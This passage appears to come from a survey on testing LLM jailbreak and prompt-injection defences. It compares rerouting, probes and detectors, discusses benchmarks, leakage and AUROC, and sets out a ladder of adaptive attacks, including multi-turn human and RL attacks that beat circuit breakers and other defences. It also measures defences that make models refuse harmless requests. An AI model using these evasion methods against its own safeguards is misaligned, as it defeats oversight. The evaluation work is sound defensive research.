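On average, rerouting did much better than adversarial training, but adversarial training had lower attack success rates on GCG (7.8% against 11.2%) and multilingual attacks (4.7% against 7.3%). The GCG result is unsurprising because the adversarially trained model had been trained against that attack. The averages depend on which attacks Zou and colleagues included and weight them equally, whereas a real attacker would choose the best one available. For Mistral, the most effective attack against each defence succeeded 68.7% of the time with adversarial training and 23.3% with rerouting.

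The comparison between rerouting and adversarial training was not matched. Zou and colleagues applied rerouting to Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. For adversarial training they used R2D2, a finished model from the team behind HarmBench, which they note was trained only with supervised fine-tuning, meaning it learned from example answers. R2D2 scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 7.53 for the rerouted model. Adversarial training or other differences in how the models learned to follow instructions could explain that gap and part of the gap in attack success. The comparison between refusal training and rerouting is cleaner because both start from the same model.

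A matched comparison starts every method from the same weights and trains it on the same examples, unless the choice of examples is part of the method. Matching compute is harder because adversarial training searches for an attack before each update, so the same number of updates takes far more processor time than it would for rerouting. Equalising processor time instead gives adversarial training fewer updates. Reporting both comparisons is probably fairest.

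The baseline also has to get as much tuning as the new design. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Compared with a typical starting point, this lowered the final error score by 0.008 on average, with a median improvement of 0.003. Their selected probe had a final error score of 0.026. If the new design gets 100 attempts and the baseline gets one, readers could easily mistake the benefit of extra attempts for a better design.

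### What capability scores miss

Most proposals report capability scores from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A fall in these scores reveals damage to the model, but few of the questions look dangerous, so the tests can miss over-refusal. Rerouting lowered Llama 3's capability scores by less than 1%, but raised its refusal rate on harmless WildChat requests from 2.2% to 6.2%.

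*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a similar gap in refusal rates with two defences that add text to the prompt. Self-Reminder adds a reminder to behave responsibly, and RPO adds wording found by optimisation. With either defence, the model refused less than 1% of questions in science, mathematics and programming tests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, it refused 12.2% with no defence, about 20.6% with Self-Reminder and 28.3% with RPO.

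Capability tests catch cruder failures. *AlphaSteer* (2025) proposes a steering method meant to leave harmless requests alone, and compares it with an earlier method that steers only when a request looks malicious. With the earlier method, the model failed every maths problem, apparently because the method misclassified them as attacks. Simply adding the refusal direction to the model's activations blocked attacks well but made the model score very low on ordinary tasks.

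A defence may also make answers worse without causing refusals, for example by adding needless disclaimers to harmless answers. A multiple-choice score doesn't measure disclaimers, but a tester can count them in answers to harmless questions with and without the defence. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that steering made one model add more of these disclaimers while its MMLU score stayed the same, but in November 2026 Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported. The effect is still plausible, but it needs new evidence before anyone relies on it.

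Measuring over-refusal requires at least two sets of harmless requests, one ordinary and one that sounds alarming. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counted both partial and complete refusals, and found higher refusal rates on XSTest, a set of alarming-sounding requests, than on requests from Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary conversations. Some defences caused far more refusals on one model than on another. The alarming-sounding requests must also not have been used to train the defence. Zou and colleagues had trained on XSTest, so it was unsuitable for testing their defence.

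*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a good format for its results, reporting each defence's attack success, compliance with harmless requests, accuracy on six capability tests and conversation score side by side. Its measure of compliance uses 1,000 ordinary requests but only 50 from XSTest. A single refusal therefore changes the XSTest result by two percentage points, so small differences between defences on XSTest mean little.

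### False positives on real traffic

A detector's false positive rate depends on the harmless requests used to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then tested them on ToxicChat, a collection of requests from real users. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics flagged 23.6% of the harmless ToxicChat requests on Llama 2 and 25.2% on Vicuna, the model in the sample claim. A linear probe did little better on Llama 2, at 19.8%. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, describe setting its threshold on ToxicChat itself, so these figures don't refute theirs. But a company that set its threshold on curated prompts could block about five times as many harmless requests as it intended.

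Even on real traffic, a single overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. It flagged 11.5% of hard negatives in conversations of several turns. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7% in the same three categories. Gemini would therefore be slightly better for the general public, but the probe would be much better for people who work in security.

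Training a detector on more varied harmless examples should help, but the evidence is mixed. Mitra reported a large reduction in false positives, but that result is unreliable, like the rest of the paper's experiments. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a probe needs both varied training data and a suitable design. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, note that earlier probes still raised false alarms over biological terms, despite plenty of harmless scientific text in their training data. Their remedy was to require several suspicious passages instead of one. Karne found that training on hard negatives could make a detector worse. A text classifier trained on them learned to discount indirect phrasing and lost the gains on unfamiliar benchmarks that it had made from other training.

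Defences also have to be compared at the same false positive rate, as Karne's tests of paired detectors show. At a 1% false positive rate, the best single detector missed 153 of 344 harmful requests. Pairing two detectors, each set to a 1% false positive rate, cut this to 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. When the best single detector was also allowed to flag 1.8%, it missed 116, so most of the apparent benefit of pairing came from allowing more false positives.

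### Computation and delay

Rerouting adds no computation after training, but detectors do. Cunningham and colleagues compared their later systems with their oldest, which used separate text classifiers for inputs and outputs. A system of two text classifiers, in which the larger checked only what the smaller had flagged, needed 27.8% as much computation as the oldest. Replacing the first classifier with a probe, and combining the probe's score with the second classifier's, reduced this to 3.5%. The version with the probe refused 0.050% of real traffic, against 0.036% for the version without it and 0.073% for the oldest system. Evaluations should report both computation and refusal rates.

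Testers should measure delay separately from computation. A detector that reads the whole reply before the user sees any of it makes everyone wait, however little computation it uses. If a detector instead checks the reply as the model writes it, most users may notice no delay. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The median delay would not include the time taken by that second check, so a tester should also report how long the slowest requests take.

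### When attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and that its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Then

attacks caught = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

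This last figure is called precision. The detector misses only five attacks, but more than 99 of every 100 requests it flags are harmless.

Even perfect recall, with all 100 attacks caught, would raise precision only to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.7% and leave about 1,000 false alarms. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500. Confirming a rate that low takes at least tens of thousands of harmless requests. In a sample of 200, a single false alarm already gives a measured rate of 0.5%.

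The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to a flag. If every flag leads to a refusal, 9,999 people get no answer. If a flag only triggers a second check, most of them may never know. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues report, a million requests would lead to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

### Why AUROC hides the problem

Papers often summarise a detector's performance with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

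That probability doesn't depend on how common malicious requests are. The detector in the million-request example would have the same AUROC if half of the requests were malicious, but nearly 99% of its flags would then be right. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of the cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct flag. If 0.1% had been attacks, 0.4% of its flags would have been right.

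AUROC also gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, while a real service may be able to tolerate only rates up to 1%. Ranking detectors by AUROC can therefore favour one that catches no attacks at those rates. For example, a detector that scores every attack above 98% of harmless requests but below the other 2% has an AUROC of 0.98, yet it catches nothing at a 1% false positive rate. A second detector scores half of the attacks above every harmless request and can't distinguish the other half from harmless requests. Its AUROC is only 0.75 (half of 1 plus half of 0.5), but it catches just over half of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

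Real detectors show milder versions of this. Karne's linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 in the test where it caught 21% of the requests that the model answered. Changes made by He and colleagues increased another probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% in relative terms, even though its AUROC was already 0.974.

Tehabsim et al. recommend measuring the false positive rate on traffic like that of the intended service, and reporting recall for each attack class at a fixed, low false positive rate. They would keep AUROC as a secondary measure of how well a detector ranks requests. He et al. also use a version of AUROC that plots the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 10% to 100%.

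## Benchmarks and held-out tests

High recall at a low false positive rate is weak evidence that a defence works if its training data included the test requests or very similar ones. This overlap happens easily because developers and testers use the same few public benchmarks. Testers therefore need to know what each benchmark contains and which parts of it the developers used in training.

### Five benchmarks

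Researchers published AdvBench in 2023 together with the GCG suffix attack. The benchmark is only a list of harmful requests, so the tester has to supply the attack, and the choice greatly affects the results. Yi and colleagues report that an undefended Llama 3 8B answered 9% of plain AdvBench requests and 78% after automated rewriting.

HarmBench adds code for automated attacks and a classifier that judges the replies. JailbreakBench pairs its harmful behaviours with harmless ones on similar themes, which helps expose a detector that reacts only to topics. StrongREJECT is best known for its scoring method, but its requests are also useful on their own. The newest of the five comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and first results.

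| Benchmark | Contents and size | What it measures | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 harmful requests | Compliance, or detection if the tester uses it on a detector | None; the tester supplies them |
| HarmBench (2024) | 400 text behaviours, some about copyright | ASR, for comparing attacks and defences | Code for many attacks; some use fixed prompts, others search afresh against each model |
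| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless counterparts | ASR under standard threat models, and over-refusal | A public archive of fixed prompts, open to new submissions |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 harmful requests | Whether the model refuses, and how useful its answer is | Any that the tester chooses |
| MLCommons v1.0 (2026) | 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm | The rise in unsafe answers under attack | 12 fixed single-turn attacks, kept secret |

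Two papers that report an ASR "on HarmBench" may have used different behaviours, attacks and judges, so their figures are hard to compare. Benchmarks also overlap. Some JailbreakBench behaviours come from AdvBench, so training a defence on AdvBench also trains it on part of the JailbreakBench test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) avoids this problem by putting both benchmarks in its training pool and testing on other collections.

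Maple and colleagues object more generally to open benchmarks because developers can train on the public prompts and tune their models to the public judge, which raises scores without making the models harder to attack.

### MLCommons' paired design

Maple and colleagues sent each request to eight open-weight models, first in its plain form and then rewritten by the jailbreak attacks. They used the same judge and settings for both versions. The measure they derive from the comparison is

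Resilience Gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

For requests about violent crime, the gap was 15.11 percentage points (98.44% − 83.33%). Across all eleven kinds of harm, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. These results exclude one of the twelve attacks because the judge couldn't assess it properly. Every attack prompt is paired with a plain version of the same request, so the difference can't be due to an unusually hard or easy set of requests.

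Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell why. The models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have made mistakes. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. A tester can check this last possibility by putting harmless requests through the same rewriting and counting refusals.

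The gap alone is a poor way to compare defences. Suppose a defence cuts unsafe answers from 12% to 2% on plain requests and from 20% to 12% under attack. The model is safer in both conditions, but the gap between the two rates grows from 8 points to 10. A model that refuses everything has a gap of zero, and so does one that answers every harmful request. A tester should therefore report both rates beside the gap.

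The results for each kind of harm are based on few requests. Eight models were each given 24 plain requests about violent crime, so the unsafe rate of 1.56% amounts to three of 192 responses. The requests also weren't a random sample. Maple and colleagues screened about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models, kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two, and favoured those that most models handled safely. Human reviewers then picked short, direct requests that would be easy to rewrite. This is a sensible way to find requests where an attack could make a difference, but the resulting rates don't estimate how often real users would get unsafe answers.

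The benchmark also leaves out multi-turn attacks and attacks that require access to a model's internals. A good score would therefore support a claim only about single-turn text attacks, and most latent-space defences are claimed to protect against more than that.

### How probes do on unseen datasets

Researchers usually hold out test data by splitting a benchmark at random, which makes the test too easy. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 18 public datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text, with about 105,000 examples in total. With random splits, the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one, the AUROC dropped to 0.912. On three other models, the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

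The probes may have been learning to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious text and five only harmless text, so any sign of which one an example came from also revealed its label. For example, if the only emails in the training data are harmless ones from the Enron archive, a probe can learn that emails are harmless. A separate classifier that Fomin trained on the activations identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because performance also dropped a lot on datasets that mixed harmful and harmless text. Seven standard remedies for this kind of problem failed to close the gap.

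The results varied widely between datasets, which an average hides. When tested on a dataset left out of its training, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. HarmBench's copyright requests may look too much like ordinary ones, which would explain part of the difference.

*BASIS* (2026) reports much better transfer. Each of its probes on Qwen3 8B was trained on one of six types of prompt injection and typically had a log-loss of 0.15 to 0.27 on the other five. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes, and a probe that gave every request a 50% chance of being an attack would score 0.69. However, the six types are closely related, and one of them combines several techniques. The text also came from the same sources throughout, which makes this an easier test than changing the whole dataset. Together, the two results suggest that a probe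 works better on a new variant of a familiar attack than on material from an unfamiliar source.

### What to hold out

Testers can fail to separate even behaviours, the most obvious thing to separate. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one released set of suffix attacks all contained the same request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so a detector could do well on the whole set by recognising that request. They built a replacement with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests without the suffixes to see what the detectors were responding to.

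Subject areas need the same care, since rerouting's protection depended largely on how closely the test resembled the training text. Holding out a language is difficult because the judge may not score replies in that language correctly. Under the HarmBench scoring instructions that Yi and colleagues reproduce, a reply counts as harmful only if it is in English or an English speaker could easily recognise it as harmful. Unless the tester translates the replies first, a successful attack in Zulu could be recorded as a failure.

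Testers often forget to hold out harmless requests. Fomin's probe flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The second figure is the relevant one for a company whose customers paste in emails. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* sets a harder test by combining unseen attacks with NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. The threshold has to stay fixed throughout testing, as it would in a real service. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that sets one threshold at a low false positive rate and uses it on every held-out dataset.

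Developers should also test a defence on a base model they did not use to design it. InjecAgent is a dataset of instructions planted in the output of an AI agent's tools. When InjecAgent was left out of training, Fomin's probe detected 98.9% of these instructions on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3.5 2B, so a developer who tested only on Llama would have missed the failure.

### Leaving out one attack family

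The same idea works for attacks, and it comes closest to testing how a defence will handle a new attack, which is what defenders care about.

1. Sort the attacks into families by method, before looking at any results.
2. Divide the behaviours into a training group and a test group, and remove near-duplicates that fall on both sides.
3. Choose one family and remove every example of it from the data for training, tuning and setting the threshold.
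4. Build the defence from the remaining families and the training behaviours. Set its threshold on harmless requests, then freeze it.
5. Attack the test behaviours with the missing family and, separately, with each of the familiar ones. Measure the false positive rate on harmless requests that the defence hasn't seen.
6. Put the family back, remove another, and start again from step 3 until every family has had its turn.

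The sorting in step 1 takes some judgement. Tehabsim and colleagues used a collection of twelve "families", but three of them are the same persuasion method with different models writing the prompts. Two others, PAIR and TAP, are both forms of automated rewriting. Leaving out PAIR while training on TAP would be a weak test, so the tester should merge closely related families.

The table shows one round of the procedure, with invented numbers for a detector set to flag 1% of harmless requests.

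| Attack family (invented data) | In training? | Attacks in test | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | Yes | 200 | 198 | 99% |
| Automated rewriting | Yes | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Role-play templates | Yes | 200 | 194 | 97% |
| **The three familiar families together** | **Yes** | **600** | **588** | **98%** |
| **Multi-turn persuasion** | **No** | **200** | **110** | **55%** |

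The detector misses 2% of attacks from families in its training data and 45% of attacks from other families. Pooling all 800 attacks would give a recall of 87%, which is too low for familiar attacks and far too high for unfamiliar ones. If all four families had been in the training data, the developer might have reported 98% recall in good faith.

Adjusting the detector after seeing the 55% means the missing family is no longer held out. Even the choice of which activations to read can have a large effect. In Fomin's experiments, reading them at the last token before the model's reply, instead of the last token of the user's message, raised detection of HarmBench from 43% to 65%. On LLMail-Inject, a collection of injected emails, the same change lowered detection from 71% to 29%. Fomin chose the layer and token for each model in the four-model comparison by their accuracy on the held-out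 datasets, so those results are probably slightly too high.

Each round needs a new detector, which takes minutes to train if it is a linear probe. Defences that retrain the language model take longer, but can still be practical. At 20 minutes per model, four rounds of representation rerouting would take 80 minutes of training, plus the time for the attacks. Rerouting doesn't train on attacks, so the rounds would test whether its settings work only against the attacks its developers used for tuning.

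### Leakage in published work

Data leakage occurs when test material, or something close to it, influences how developers build a defence. Zou and colleagues describe rerouting as robust to "unseen attacks", and they did not train on any attacks. But they chose their hyperparameters, such as how strongly to push activations away from their original direction, using static attacks from HarmBench's validation set. The HarmBench test set contains different behaviours, so the results show that rerouting works on new requests. They are weaker evidence that it works on new kinds of attack, because some of the attack methods may have been the same in both sets.

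This doubt applies less to the attacks on embeddings and internal activations. An attacker has to compute these attacks on the target model itself, so they can't have been among the static cases.

Zou and colleagues' over-refusal training data has a clearer leak, because it included XSTest's requests, which sound alarming but are harmless. A low refusal rate on XSTest would therefore be little evidence that the model answers other harmless requests. Training on such requests is reasonable, provided the test uses a different set.

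LATPC, the defence by Yi and colleagues, has a similar weakness. They used alarming but harmless requests from the OR-Bench collection for training, for the run-time correction and for the over-refusal test. They kept the training and correction requests separate, but don't report checking that the 130 test requests were separate from both. Even if no request appears twice, the test requests share a source and style with the others. Even on this test, over-refusal rose from 10.0% for the undefended Llama 3 8B to 26.2% with LATPC, or 36.2% according to another of their tables. It could be higher on requests from a fresh collection.

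*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) directly measured the overlap between training and test data for a newer generation of prompt-injection detectors. It reports that the detectors' documentation gives results on the developers' own test sets, or on sets derived from AgentDojo, a public test environment for AI agents.

Even careful evaluators can use the same model to develop attacks and to test them. Maple and colleagues chose their attack settings on about 15 separate requests and had a rule against testing any model used to create an attack. After the run, they discovered that one version of Qwen 2.5 7B had served both purposes. This could make the model look more vulnerable than it is, because the attacks may suit it unusually well. They kept the result and disclosed the overlap so that readers could allow for it.

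### What LATPC's 0% means

Yi and colleagues report that LATPC reduced the success rate of two fixed attack sets to 0% on Llama 3 8B. People wrote the jailbreaks in one set, and GPTFUZZER generated the other by varying jailbreak templates. They ran the same attacks on three other models. The figures are attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent.

| Model | Human-written: no defence | Human-written: LATPC | GPTFUZZER: no defence | GPTFUZZER: LATPC |
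|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.2 | 1.9 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.8 | 11.3 | 54.7 | 34.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 14.5 | 81.8 | 46.5 |

The two 0% results show that LATPC stopped those prompts on that model, but the improvement was small because the undefended model already resisted about 94% of them. The Mistral results are better evidence that the defence has an effect, because far more attacks succeeded without it. They also show that it doesn't always reduce attack success to zero. Even an observed rate of 0% doesn't mean the true rate is zero, since if 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

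Other attacks did succeed on Llama 3. PAIR succeeded on 17.0% of HarmBench behaviours. An attack that searches at random for effective wording succeeded on 63.0% of AdvBench requests. For the same attack on HarmBench, one of the paper's tables gives 13.8% and another gives 30.8%. Yi and colleagues call it the "Adaptive Attack", but that is the name of a published method, and they don't describe tuning it against LATPC. A fixed set of prompts is useful for checking that an update hasn't broken a defence, but it doesn't test the defence against an attacker who tries something else when the first prompt fails.

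### Multi-turn human jailbreaks as a change of distribution

In 2024, researchers usually tested latent-space defences with automated attacks that fitted into one message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead gave experienced human attackers an ordinary chat window. The attackers had text-only access and couldn't prefill the model's answers, but each could send as many messages as they liked within 30 minutes per behaviour. Up to three people independently tried to elicit each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, and human reviewers and a language model checked the successes.

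They attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Three used latent-space methods: representation rerouting, latent adversarial training, and Cygnet, a closed model from Zou and colleagues that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. The fourth, DERTA, trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer.

Human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of behaviours against Cygnet, for which Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% success rate under every text attack they tried. Against the three open defences, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the share of behaviours broken by at least one of six automated attacks. Successful human attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes against rerouting, 17.3 against latent adversarial training and 16.5 against Cygnet.

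Automated tests also ranked the defences wrongly. Cygnet had looked stronger than rerouting, but the human attackers found it easier to break, so their success rate against rerouting was below 70.4%. A developer who chose between the two by automated score would have picked the one more vulnerable to human attackers.

The study also included RMU, a method that retrains a model's activations to remove hazardous knowledge. The attackers spent 240 hours in total trying to recover biological knowledge from the retrained model with 43 questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

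These comparisons changed several things at once. The attackers were people instead of programs, they used conversations instead of single messages, and they could vary how random the model's replies were. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison. Their HarmBench experiment didn't include an undefended Llama 3, so it can't show how much protection the defences still gave. Bullwinkel and colleagues used an automated multi-turn attack and found a gap of ten points between the original and rerouted models, which suggests that the protection was modest. But the number of turns does seem to matter, since 91.6% of the successful HarmBench conversations needed more than one.

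Li and colleagues released 537 successful jailbreaks containing 2,912 prompts, or about 5.4 prompts each. The collection is a convenient test for newer defences, but an easier one than the original study, because the recorded prompts stay the same when a new model answers differently, and developers can now train on them.

The newest comparable data come from a 2026 Cisco study, summarised in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Cisco tested 15 closed commercial models with about 30,000 single-turn prompts and more than 1,400 multi-turn conversations. The attack success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with one turn to 73% with several. The rates for Anthropic's Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. A version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn rate, at 88%. The rates for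 Amazon's three Nova models fell with several turns, and one of them had the lowest multi-turn rate, at about 8%.

These results are for whole products, so they don't isolate the effect of any latent-space defence. They show that the gap Li and colleagues found persists in newer models, though it doesn't always favour the multi-turn attacker. A single-turn score is therefore a poor guide to multi-turn risk, which may be higher or lower.

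### Tests that developers can't see in advance

A private test set is the simplest protection against leakage. MLCommons divides its larger collection of more than 24,000 safety prompts per language into a public practice set and a private official set. For the jailbreak benchmark, it publishes the broad categories of attack but shares the prompts and code only with authorised reviewers. But the 264 underlying requests came from the public practice set, so a developer may have trained on them in their plain form. Maple and colleagues plan to draw future requests from the private set.

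Keeping a test private makes it harder to check. Outsiders can't look for flawed prompts or repeat the experiment, so they have to trust the organisation that holds the data. Keeping the test private also limits which systems researchers can test, since sending a prompt to a company's server reveals it to the company. Maple and colleagues left out closed models partly for this reason.

Collecting the test after the developers have frozen the defence gives a stronger guarantee, because they can't have trained on its prompts. Li and colleagues collected their attacks this way for the defences they studied. The main drawback is labour. If three people each spend 30 minutes on each of 240 behaviours, testing one defence could take up to 360 hours, not counting review. Li and colleagues estimate that human testing is orders of magnitude more expensive than automated attacks. A developer who revises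 the defence after seeing the results also needs a newly collected test.

A public challenge spreads the work over many volunteers and brings in ideas that a small team might miss, as in Nasr and colleagues' competition. The organisers have to keep a target system running, attract skilled entrants and check their submissions. They also have little control over which behaviours and methods get attention, because entrants focus on whatever scores points.

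Data from public challenges can be reused as held-out tests. LLMail-Inject, one of the datasets that Fomin held out, comes from a public contest in which entrants adapted their prompt injections to the systems they were attacking. Fomin's probe caught 71.4% of nearly 10,000 entries without having trained on any of them. However, the entrants were attacking other systems and could not adjust their attacks after the probe caught them.

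## Testing against established and adaptive attacks

When a detector catches an attacker's request, the attacker can reword it, switch to another method or read a paper about the defence. To find out how much this weakens the defence, a tester can give attackers more freedom in steps, from people who ask directly for something harmful to experts who know how the defence works.

### A ladder of attacks

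| Rung | Access and knowledge | Minimum budget per behaviour | A low ASR supports the claim that the defence stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct requests with repeated sampling | Text only; no knowledge of the defence | 100 replies | People who ask plainly and keep asking |
| 2. Established automated attacks at published settings | Whatever each attack needs; no knowledge of the defence | The published budget, and at least 512 replies for text-only attacks | People who run public attack tools as they find them |
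| 3. The same attacks, tuned against the defence | The same access; full knowledge of the design | As for rung 2, after 40 hours of tuning | People who can adapt those tools after reading about the defence |
| 4. Attacks given the detector's score | As for rung 3, plus the score for every attempt | As for rung 3 | People who can see how close each attempt came to passing |
| 5. Human experts told how the defence works | A chat window, a full description and any tools they like | Three people for 30 minutes each | Skilled people with that much time |

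The 512 replies and the 30 minutes match published studies. The other numbers are judgement calls, and a tester with more resources should raise them.

A defence that fails on rung 2 can't be robust to the attackers on rung 3, because an attacker who can tune a public tool can also run it untuned. However, a low ASR on rung 2 provides very little evidence that the defence is robust on rung 3.

Repetition matters even for the simplest attacks, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

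An attacker who can see the detector's score can tell whether each attempt came closer to succeeding than the last, whereas a refusal shows only that the attempt failed. Few companies would show customers this score, but anyone who has downloaded an open detector can compute it. A model defended by retraining has no detector, so the nearest equivalent is to give the attacker access to the activations that the training was meant to change.

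Rung 2 needs several attacks, because a defence may stop one class and not another. A minimum suite might look like this.

| Attack class | Access | Minimum budget per behaviour | When to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Text only | 20 templates, five replies to each | Always |
| Automated rewriting | Text only | 512 replies | Always |
| Automated multi-turn persuasion | Text only | 50 conversations of up to ten turns | Always |
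| Optimised suffix | White-box | 500 steps of 512 queries | Always; for a hosted model, run it on a local copy or a similar open model |
| Prefilled answer | The weights, or a service that allows prefilling | 100 replies | If attackers could have this access |
| Change to input embeddings | White-box | Five searches from different starting points | If the weights are public, or the claim is "attack-agnostic" |
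| Prompt injection | Control of a document the model reads | 800 queries | If the claim covers injection |

An attack that almost always fails on one model can work reliably on another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded on every request to Llama 3 but on only 2% of requests to Llama 2. A tester who had tried only that attack on Llama 2 would have thought the model very safe.

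In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 established attacks on ten models and recorded how many tokens each attack used. Attacks that used more tokens were not reliably stronger. On Llama 3 8B, CodeAttacker used the fewest, about 900 per request, and succeeded on 57.5% of requests, while the rewriting attack PAIR used about 74,000 and succeeded on 37%. The attack that used the most, about 444,000, was the strongest on that model, at 97%, but it never succeeded against three newer commercial models.

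Reusing attack prompts written for another model takes less work than writing new ones for the target, but it is an unreliable test. Xu and colleagues wrote attacks against four models and tried them on three others. The average success rate ranged from about 4% to 43%, depending on the method. A low success rate from reused prompts may therefore mean only that the prompts didn't transfer.

Xu and colleagues also tested two latent-space defences on this rung. Hidden State Guard, a detector that reads activations, cut the success of 11 of the 13 attacks on Llama 3 8B by at least 97%, but cut the success of a multi-turn attack and a multilingual one by less than half. Circuit breakers reduced the success of every attack, but that of the multi-turn attack fell by only 24% and that of CodeAttacker by 29%. CodeAttacker, a 900-token attack that uses no gradients and is not designed to counter rerouting,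 still succeeded about 41% of the time.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most of the evidence about the higher rungs comes from the study that Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025. They chose 12 defences, the majority of which had originally reported an ASR near zero, and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work. The attacks came from four families:

- Gradient-based attacks had white-box access and the standard GCG budget. Nasr and colleagues used them on only one defence, because they consider this family unreliable against language models.
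- Reinforcement learning trained an attacker model by rewarding its more successful attempts. For each test case it ran 32 sessions of five attempts. The attacker model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
- Automated search used a language model to improve on earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. Against detectors, it also received the detector's score and verdict.
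- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could submit text and watch what the target did with it.

| Kind of defence | Defence | ASR under automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Retraining | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
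| Text filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

Static attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's task hidden and raises an alarm if both runs take the same actions. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when given a description of the method and its implementation.

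PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in between 47% and 81% with a defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger budget to raise these figures, but they did not test this.

They also warn that the figures are not comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the tasks, the definition of success and the attack all vary. The 71% and the 100% in the table don't show that PIGuard is better than circuit breakers, which address a different problem.

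Circuit breakers are the only latent-space defence among the 12. The reinforcement-learning attack got past them on every HarmBench behaviour. Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers with defences trained on known attacks, and conclude that such training doesn't carry over to new ones. This explanation doesn't quite fit rerouting, which uses no attacks in training. Whatever the reason, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method works against any attack.

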